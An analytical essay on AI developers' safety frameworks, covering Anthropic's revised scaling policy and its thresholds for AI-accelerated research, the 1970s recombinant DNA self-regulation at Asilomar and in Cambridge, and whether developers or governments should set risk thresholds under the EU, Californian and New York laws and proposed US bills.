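Williams and Freund of GovAI disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They set out three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the pause commitment and follow it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and invoke the exception when necessary, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something in its place. They think the third was the best because an honest policy is better than a strict one that nobody will follow.

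In Argyris and Schön's terms, GovAI is praising Anthropic for bringing its espoused theory into line with its theory-in-use. GovAI already doubted that the company would pause. The old promise may still have had some effect, because breaking it would have attracted public criticism and perhaps regulators' attention. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic would face much less trouble for admitting to an unacceptable risk in a risk report than for breaking a promise to pause.

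They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the better reporting. They think Anthropic could have replaced the pause commitment with promises that were easier to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability level. These suggestions are persuasive because Karnofsky's objections don't apply to them. A company can count its safety staff without solving any scientific problem, and can maintain the number without having to stop developing models.

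Other critics were angrier. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the old policy had meant that Anthropic would stop building AI tools if it could no longer control them. Futurism wrote that the new one "flagrantly contradicts" the company's reason for existing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. If employees used the policy to reassure people who worried that Anthropic was speeding up AI development, those people supported the company in exchange for a promise it later withdrew.

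Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. But he complains that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow". He wants them to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a weaker commitment is dishonourable. He says he would have supported a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

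Karnofsky's standard would work well if outsiders could judge a revision's merits, but they usually can't, because the evidence about models, costs and competitors is inside the company. When only the people who benefit from a change can assess it, some presumption against loosening a policy is reasonable. He is right that this presumption discourages companies from making promises at all. The public could relax the presumption if an independent reviewer had access to the evidence, so developers would benefit from having one.

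In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, with whom he was arguing about a leaked AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He said that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

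Anthropic made the Mythos decision at its own discretion, so the decision doesn't resolve the complaint about broken promises. Amodei argued that the company can raise industry standards only if it stays at the frontier, but that is also an argument against any promise that might make it fall behind. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with taking stands that required sacrifices but called it "frustrating". He was not sure that Anthropic's draft bill would have been better than nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. GovAI had suggested that Anthropic prove its sincerity by pressing harder for strong regulation, so the dispute over the bill probably did little to restore trust.

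### The changing threshold for AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research more often than any other.

| Version | What would count |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No threshold for AI research; early signs that a model could copy itself and survive independently would trigger stronger safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development; self-copying only prompts more tests and faster preparation |
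| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: a model can fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically speed up AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Progress in AI capabilities doubles; a doubling of researchers' productivity is not enough |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress doubles in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

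Version 3.0 removed the lower of the two levels, so the current threshold is based on the higher one. Anthropic described the clarification in version 3.1 as minor, but the old wording had two very different readings. In Anthropic's example, half of normal progress comes from computing power and half from better algorithms. Cotra assumes that progress in algorithms grows with the square root of researchers' labour. On that assumption, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.41 times as fast, and overall progress would be (1 + 1.41) / 2, or about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic would therefore have reached the threshold when AI sped up progress by about 20% if the wording meant doubling researchers' productivity, but only at 100% if it meant doubling overall progress.

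Some heavy users of an earlier model had already said that it doubled their productivity. Such reports are unreliable, but they show that a threshold based on productivity might soon have been met. Anthropic says it had always meant a doubling of progress. The wording of version 2.1 supports this, since its higher level concerned the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of individual researchers.

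Version 3.4 also excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI, and AI tools restored it, AI would be doubling the rate of progress, but the company would see no acceleration. Anthropic decided not to count this because the trend might just continue. It wants to detect the start of self-reinforcing improvement, in which better models produce even better ones at an increasing pace. The new wording fits this aim, but Anthropic could now depend on AI for half of its progress without reaching the threshold.

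The same update reduced the number of employees entitled to see the complete risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and its growing workforce. The change matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much. But Anthropic must now disclose every redaction, at least in general terms.

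Taken alone, adopting a narrower threshold four months before it applied looks like retreat. But Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November, when it could have pointed out that its newest released model had not crossed it. This partly supports Karnofsky's prediction that companies will be more honest about dangerous abilities if admitting to them has less drastic consequences. The declaration is also what one would expect if it no longer required Anthropic to do very much.

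Outside scrutiny has gone further than version 3.0 required. Karnofsky wrote in February that Anthropic was not ready to promise regular external reviews, because reviewers would see highly sensitive information and the company had almost no experience of working with them. He hoped that promising reviews at a later threshold would encourage it to start practising at once. This modest promise led to better practice, and by September Anthropic had granted outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

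### What would people have promised years ago?

Retroactive commitments can expose retreat by holding developers to what they would have promised several years earlier. Their weakness is that someone has to guess, with hindsight, what that promise would have been.

The published versions avoid this problem because they record what Anthropic promised. The evidence in them is mixed. The 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself, which it defined as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this level of ability was not dangerous enough to need those safeguards. Keeping the original promise might have meant spending a lot of effort on a minor risk.

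The old rule on AI research looks better in hindsight. GovAI notes that version 3.0 took its new threshold from Anthropic's earlier definition of the higher level for AI research, and later versions made that threshold harder to reach. Anthropic declared the threshold met less than nine months after dropping the pause commitment. Under version 2.2, as generally understood, the company would then have needed security against state-backed thieves. Without that security, it would have had to pause or publicly invoke the exception that applied when competitors were careless.

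Anthropic has since done part of this voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed some training as well as pausing general releases of new advanced models. In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The November pause doesn't clearly contradict him, because the policy did not require it, but it suggests that pausing was more plausible than the debate over version 3.0 assumed.

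Anthropic also added a promise that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If a new frontier model arrived every three months, the wait would cover about 15% of the time between models, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the effect on speed would be small. The promise is still precise and easy to understand. Anthropic calls it an experiment, so the company could say now when it will review the results and who will take part.

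Old promises are more useful for comparison than as binding rules. When a developer loosens its framework, it could keep reporting for a year or two what the previous version would have required. Anthropic would then have had to write in November that its old policy required security it did not have, and justify continuing without it. The report would take almost no work to produce, and it would avoid the pressure Karnofsky described, because a company has less reason to deny reaching a threshold when the only consequence is having to report it.

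## What does the recombinant DNA case show about scientists setting their own limits?

In the 1970s, molecular biologists wrote rules for their own research with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The rules matched a laboratory's precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and the biologists loosened them a few years later. The US government's biosafety levels apply the same idea to dangerous organisms. Anthropic loosely modelled the AI Safety Levels in its first policy on these biosafety levels.

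Many writers have praised the biologists for holding back before anyone came to harm. STS scholars have been more critical, mainly because the people who wanted to do the research also decided which of its problems to discuss.

### From a moratorium to federal guidelines

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, the teacher of a summer course she attended feared that an escaped strain could spread cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog DNA inside bacteria. Their success suggested that bacteria could one day make human hormones, and that dangerous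 genes could cross from one species to another.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Cohen, Boyer and seven others published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

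In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Harold Green, a specialist in law and science, recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of five nonscientists the organisers invited. The participants agreed that most of the work could go ahead with suitable containment. The table gives examples from the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

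| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
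| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria that grow only in the laboratory |
| Too serious for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes | None adequate, so scientists should wait |

The last row amounts to a pause commitment. The participants also expected to get some things wrong. They called the risk ratings "interim assignments", wanted standards to be strictest at the beginning, and proposed annual meetings to revise the ratings up or down.

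The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and separate requirements for weakened bacteria. The committee that drafted them consisted mainly of biomedical researchers. The guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding, so a company that used its own money could ignore them.

The guidelines required periodic reviews, and the NIH held an open meeting in December 1977 to consider relaxing them (Carlson and Goldhaber, *Recombinant DNA*, 1977). The NIH began relaxing them in late 1978. By then scientists had bred a strain of *E. coli* that sunlight, detergent or bile would kill. They had also used a P4 laboratory to try some of the experiments they feared most, with reassuring results, according to the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations (*The People vs. Recombinant DNA*, 2025). Harvard had planned a P3 laboratory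 for recombinant DNA, but the rules were relaxed so much that the university turned the space into offices.

### What the biologists left out

The organisers of Asilomar kept the discussion to laboratory safety. According to Yi, the virologist David Baltimore announced at the opening session that participants would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or military uses of recombinant DNA. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who controlled the direction of research, but they did not invite him.

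George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said in 1977 that people turned to safety "with relief" because it was smaller and more manageable than the question of where genetic engineering was heading. But the narrower debate also left out some questions of safety. The geneticist George Church, who was doing this research at Harvard at the time, says in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored bioterrorism.

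The discussion also left out commerce. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer, the named inventors, had signed the letter asking for a pause. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, but few of the scientists at Asilomar knew about it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976.

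Stanford argued that the patent would make research safer, because the university could require companies to follow the NIH guidelines in return for a licence. Yi finds little evidence that this worked. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing to copy the insulin gene and used a bacterial DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

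The critics also say that the biologists kept outsiders from regulating them. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. Scientists lobbied against them, Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill, and none passed. Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the historian Susan Wright calls the failure to regulate private research a "non-decision". Wright's account of an NIH hearing, which Yi summarises, shows that dissenters had raised this gap before the guidelines came out. Some wanted rules for private research, while others wanted more public representation or more evidence about the risks before experiments multiplied.

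*CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, in *Issues in Science and Technology*) warns against using "Asilomar-in-memory", a mythical version of the meeting, as a model for governing gene editing. It argues that the public should help decide which futures to pursue, because technologies shape how people live and what they come to regard as normal. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut 2025) argues that Asilomar's approach to scientific self-regulation is a more important legacy than its specific rules. If so, AI developers may have inherited from Asilomar both a scale of safety levels and the practice of deciding which dangers belong on it.

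### The defence of Asilomar

The biologists stopped although they had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and some of them were worse off as a result. Mertz lost her experiment, and Cohen and Boyer got the patent. AI developers have seldom made a comparable sacrifice, although Anthropic's delay of Claude Mythos Preview and its pause in November 2026 come close.

The biologists also asked a public agency, the NIH, to take over. Once it adopted the guidelines, a scientist who ignored them risked losing a grant, so the rules no longer depended on goodwill. It is therefore too simple to say that scientists wanted only to regulate themselves, though they played a large part in writing the federal rules and later fought stronger ones.

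The loosening of the NIH guidelines was closer to planned adaptation than most revisions of frontier safety frameworks have been. The participants at Asilomar had said in advance that the rules should change with the evidence, the guidelines required reviews, and the NIH held its meeting in public. The NIH also had new evidence about the risk. Commercial pressure was growing at the same time, and Yi thinks it contributed. The evidence and the pressure probably both played a part, but the evidence alone would have justified some loosening.

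The case looks better in hindsight because the research proved much safer than many biologists had feared. That also means nobody knows whether the rules would have contained a dangerous organism, though the breach in San Francisco suggests that they might not have.

### The residents who judged the research

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, people outside the field had a chance to judge the biologists' rules. In June 1976 a local newspaper ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard," about the university's planned P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university, called public hearings. The first took place the day the NIH released its guidelines. Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room didn't know their abbreviations, and asked whether they could guarantee that there was no risk.

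Vellucci wanted to ban all recombinant DNA research in the city for two years. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and later extended the moratorium while the board finished its work.

The city manager, James Sullivan (1976), explained in a letter how he had chosen the members. He decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the third. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because they were the ones who disagreed and few would come without a fixed opinion.

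Sullivan instead chose Cambridge residents with different backgrounds. They included a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, a former city councillor, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. His list had nine names, with the city's health commissioner as chair, but the board had seven or eight members according to later accounts. The members were not a random sample of the city, and several had relevant expertise. One member, the Tufts University scholar Sheldon Krimsky, had ties to Science for the People, an activist group that criticised the research.

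The board met twice a week for more than four months. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It could hire consultants, examine laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' own safety committees. Scheffler describes it as a "citizen[s'] court" that wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". That standard was demanding, but more workable than the guarantee of zero risk that Vellucci wanted.

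In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. Laboratories would have to train all staff, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether bacteria had survived in workers' bodies, and put a community representative on their safety committees. Most importantly, every P3 experiment would have to use specially weakened bacteria.

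The former mayor, Daniel Hayes, who chaired the board by then, explained that members wanted this rule as an extra precaution in case the NIH moved some experiments from P4 down to P3. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rule was stricter than necessary. But Dalton writes in *DNA, Eventually* that Meselson and Wald, who disagreed about almost everything else in the dispute, both praised the board's work.

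The council adopted nearly all the recommendations in February by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to everyone in the city, including companies with no federal money. It banned experiments that required stricter containment than P3 with weakened bacteria, set a fine of $200 a day and let the health commissioner close a laboratory. If the NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, scientists in Cambridge needed approval from a new city committee before they could use the lower level, a requirement that has no equivalent in AI developers' frameworks.

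The case is good evidence that people without training in a field can understand a technical dispute well enough to make a sensible decision, if they have time, access to both sides and the power to ask for documents. The board borrowed its extra precautions from other groups' reports, but choosing among experts' proposals was most of its job. Its rule on weakened bacteria also showed foresight, since the NIH later relaxed its guidelines. The case is weaker evidence about ordinary citizens in general, because Sullivan picked the members and few people could give up a hundred hours.

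The board also had a narrow task. Sullivan had asked about public health, and the members wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside their charge. The board therefore considered much the same question as the scientists at Asilomar, whether the research was safe enough, but this time residents decided the answer.

Some scientists found the ordinance restrictive. Baltimore complained that it forbade research the NIH allowed, and the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took some gene-copying experiments to Britain. Companies reacted to local rules in different ways. When Biogen, a biotechnology firm Gilbert had helped found, looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge because "the battle" over regulation there was over. Neighboring Somerville had no such rules, and when another firm tried to open a laboratory there, alarmed residents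 and officials drove it away. Some Californian firms moved to more lenient towns, but by 2024 about ninety communities around Boston had followed Cambridge and adopted their own rules.

Local oversight was also fragile. By 1979 the city's new committee had lost so many members that it could not enforce anything, and Biogen's enquiry revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance the year before. The city passed a revised version in 1981, after negotiating with Biogen.

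### How far the analogy holds for AI

An escaped bacterium can multiply, and anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them, so both biologists and AI developers need protections in place before an accident or theft. In both cases, the people who knew most about the danger also had the most to gain from continuing the work.

Biologists could usually assign a containment level before an experiment began because they knew which DNA and bacteria they planned to use, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Biologists could also rely on weakened bacteria if physical barriers failed, but AI has no dependable equivalent once someone has stolen a model's weights.

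Like SPICE's funders, the NIH could withhold money, but no agency has that power over AI developers. Recent laws in California and the European Union fill part of this gap. Cambridge filled it for biology with its ordinary public health powers, and firms accepted this partly because they needed building permits, sewers and bank loans. AI developers also need buildings and loans, but a town that hosts a data centre is in no more danger from a model than anywhere else. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee made a similar argument in 1976, saying that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". Cambridge residents could reply that they were in more danger than others because they lived next to the laboratories' drains.

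The commercial stakes were also much smaller. Genentech had $100,000 in venture capital in mid-1976, whereas Anthropic expected to raise at least $56 billion from its share offering in November 2026. If the race to copy one gene made researchers careless about the NIH rules, AI developers should expect far more pressure on their own rules.

AI is also moving faster than recombinant DNA research did. Almost two years passed between the biologists' letter and the NIH guidelines. Less than eighteen months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A developer that deliberated as long as the biologists did would have replaced its models by the time it finished writing rules for them.

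Speed also affects what people can learn from experience. Once biologists had shown that a weakened strain died outside the laboratory, they could rely on that result in every later experiment with the strain. A reassuring test of an AI model provides much less evidence about a more capable successor. The biologists' best reason for loosening their rules was several years of evidence suggesting that the danger was small, and AI developers will seldom have such evidence about the model they are about to train.

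## Who should set the thresholds, developers or governments?

In the 1970s, biologists drafted limits on their own research, and a public agency that controlled their grants then took over those limits. AI developers still write their own limits, and many critics want governments to set the thresholds instead. But setting the thresholds involves four separate powers, and the body best suited to one may handle another poorly.

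| Power | The decision | Who makes it now |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptable risk | How likely may a catastrophe of a given size be? | Developers, mostly without stating it |
| Translating it into a capability threshold | Which ability would push the risk past that level? | Developers |
| Judging whether a model has reached the threshold | Does this model have the ability, or can testers not rule it out? | Developers, with some help from outside evaluators and government testers |
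| Enforcing the response | Who can make a developer add safeguards or wait? | Mostly developers, though the European Commission has legal powers and the White House has informal ones |

How much risk is acceptable is a value judgment that cannot be settled by testing a model. Translating that judgment into a capability threshold takes technical knowledge of both models and the people who might misuse them. Whoever judges whether a model has crossed the threshold needs access to the model and independence from its developer, and whoever enforces the threshold needs authority over the developer.

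In aviation, regulators and manufacturers divide these powers. US regulators say failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, as Koessler and colleagues note. Manufacturers work out what this means for each part of an aircraft, and regulators decide whether the aircraft may fly. None of the AI laws described below contains an equivalent figure.

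### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

A risk threshold like the one in aviation combines a probability with an amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend using one to set a capability threshold in three steps. Someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Experts then map the ways a model could lead to that harm and identify the capability level at which the risk would become too high.

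Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is allowed to add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Twenty groups a year attempt such an attack. Each group has to complete five stages, from idea to release, and has a 10% chance of completing each stage without the model. If the stages are independent, each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model.

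Let *p* be the chance of completing each stage with the model's help, and *b* the share of groups that the safeguards prevent from getting that help. The model then adds roughly this much to the yearly chance of an attack:

20 × (1 − *b*) × (*p*⁵ − 0.1⁵)

Without safeguards, this reaches 1 in 1,000 when *p* is about 14%. Safeguards that keep the model's help from 99% of the groups raise the limit on *p* to about 35%. Above that, the developer would have to withhold the model. The table also includes results for a stricter and a looser risk threshold.

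| Acceptable added risk per year | Safeguards become due when *p* reaches | Safeguards that stop 99% are no longer enough when *p* reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 35% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 55% |

In this example, people who disagree a hundredfold about acceptable risk would require safeguards at 11% and 22%. This gap matters to testers because smaller effects take much larger trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling 14% from 10% at a single stage, they would need about 900 people in each group of a trial, compared with about 140 to tell 22% from 10%. If 200 groups of attackers made the attempt each year instead of 20, the effect would be the same as making the risk threshold ten times stricter.

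Setting a threshold requires value judgements beyond choosing the acceptable probability of harm. Someone has to decide which harms count. A one-year limit would exclude a weapon that takes several years to build, and a rule that counts only direct harm would exclude job losses. Someone also has to weigh the harm against a model's benefits and the cost of safeguards. British safety law, for example, often requires companies to reduce a risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. When the evidence is uncertain, a cautious regulator will accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers.

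The choice of baseline can affect how much risk developers take. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies' baselines include the models they expect from competitors, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Other industries have no common standard for acceptable risk. The yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

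Koessler and colleagues still want companies to base most decisions on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A risk threshold would give those capability thresholds a justification that outsiders could examine. It would also show whether a company was tolerating much more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. However, a fixed limit on risk would give a company a reason to produce low risk estimates.

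A good translation must also be precise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does badly by this standard, since well-informed people disagreed in 2026 about whether the company had crossed it.

### The case for developers

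Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers and society's weak points. In the example, a company could estimate *p* and a government could estimate the number of attacks, but neither could set the threshold alone. This is a good reason to involve developers in the translation, but not to leave it entirely to them.

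Developers can also correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic took only a year to relax its 2023 rule on models that could copy themselves. If a legislature had put that rule into law, it might still apply.

Companies that write their own frameworks can also try different approaches. OpenAI explains in detail how it tries to get a model's best performance in tests, Amazon spends nearly three pages on its security systems, and the Abu Dhabi company G42 links specific security measures to each level of capability. A regulator could study these approaches before deciding what to require of every developer.

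But developers have been slow to adopt each other's best ideas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks. The median score was 18%, while a company that copied the best practice on every point would score 54%.

### How independent graders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving phrases such as "we may consider" lower marks than firm promises. One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results.

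| Area | Best framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%.

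The grades were especially poor on acceptable risk. No developer said how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. xAI specified a size of harm, more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no probability. Almost none described seeking outside guidance or public input. In effect, developers set the acceptable level of risk through their choice of safeguards, which makes that level hard for anyone else to dispute.

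The frameworks were also vague about the other three powers. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds, and none set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. No company promised in its framework not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

xAI shows how easily a developer can change a threshold it wrote for itself. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, left them out. xAI may have had other reasons for removing them, but a company free to set its own thresholds didn't have to explain.

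The grades have limits, several of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They judged documents rather than behaviour, so a company with careful staff but a short policy would score badly. They checked whether a framework described a process, but didn't assess whether the process was any good. SaferAI also helped write the G42 framework that it ranked third, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that came first.

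The rankings also depend on the method. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted other evidence about their safety practices. The low scores therefore suggest that outsiders can check little in the frameworks, but they are weaker evidence that one developer is safer than another.

### What the laws require

A government can regulate companies that would never set thresholds voluntarily, and it can represent people who bear the risk without sharing the profits. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. So far, lawmakers have mostly required developers to have thresholds and let them choose the thresholds themselves.

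| | European Union | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on companies earning over $500 million a year | Much the same as California |
| What must they do? | Assess and reduce risks; signatories of the code of practice send a framework to the AI Office | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours |
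| Who chooses the capability thresholds? | The developer, subject to the AI Office's review | The developer | The developer |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's code of practice is the most demanding of the three. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For each, the developer must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, including one tier that its model has not yet reached. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable under criteria it writes itself. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the duties in the EU's AI Act bind all developers that sell in Europe.

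Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's access to the European market and fine the developer. The AI Act sets neither an acceptable level of risk nor a capability threshold, but the Commission could reject criteria it considers too lax when it reviews a developer's framework.

California's law aims instead at disclosure by the largest companies, a duty that Senator Scott Wiener added to his bill in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This partly answers how much risk is acceptable, but the law gives no probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher,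 at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. A fine of $1 million would also have little effect on a company as large as Anthropic or OpenAI, apart from the bad publicity.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The changes Hochul negotiated removed that ban, brought the law closer to California's, and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

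These laws set thresholds for a developer's revenue and the computing power used to train its models, both of which are easy to measure, but none sets a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues think computing power is useful for deciding which models deserve closer attention, but too crude a measure of danger for deciding which ones a company may release.

### Unpublished federal standards and three bills

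President Trump opposes regulating AI, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), but his administration has gained considerable influence over the release of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In August 2026, the White House met the major developers and settled on a voluntary framework for reviewing their models, but it did not publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

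The think tank Center for American Progress argues that Trump now runs "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without explicit authority from Congress. It says the administration decides what standards models must meet, who sees the models early and when companies may release them. If so, the US government already holds all four powers to some degree. But nobody outside the process can tell what risk the administration considers acceptable, or whether it treats every company alike. Advocacy groups made a similar point in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked the president to release the framework.

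Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate, public voluntary accord in September 2026, and in December they agreed on deadlines with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the companies set their own standards.

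Congress has three major bills to choose from. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), but they distribute the powers differently.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards? | The government | The regulator, which would license models | No binding federal safety standards |
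| Who tests the models? | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| When can the government intervene? | It can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | Every advanced model needs approval before release | It can block dangerous models |

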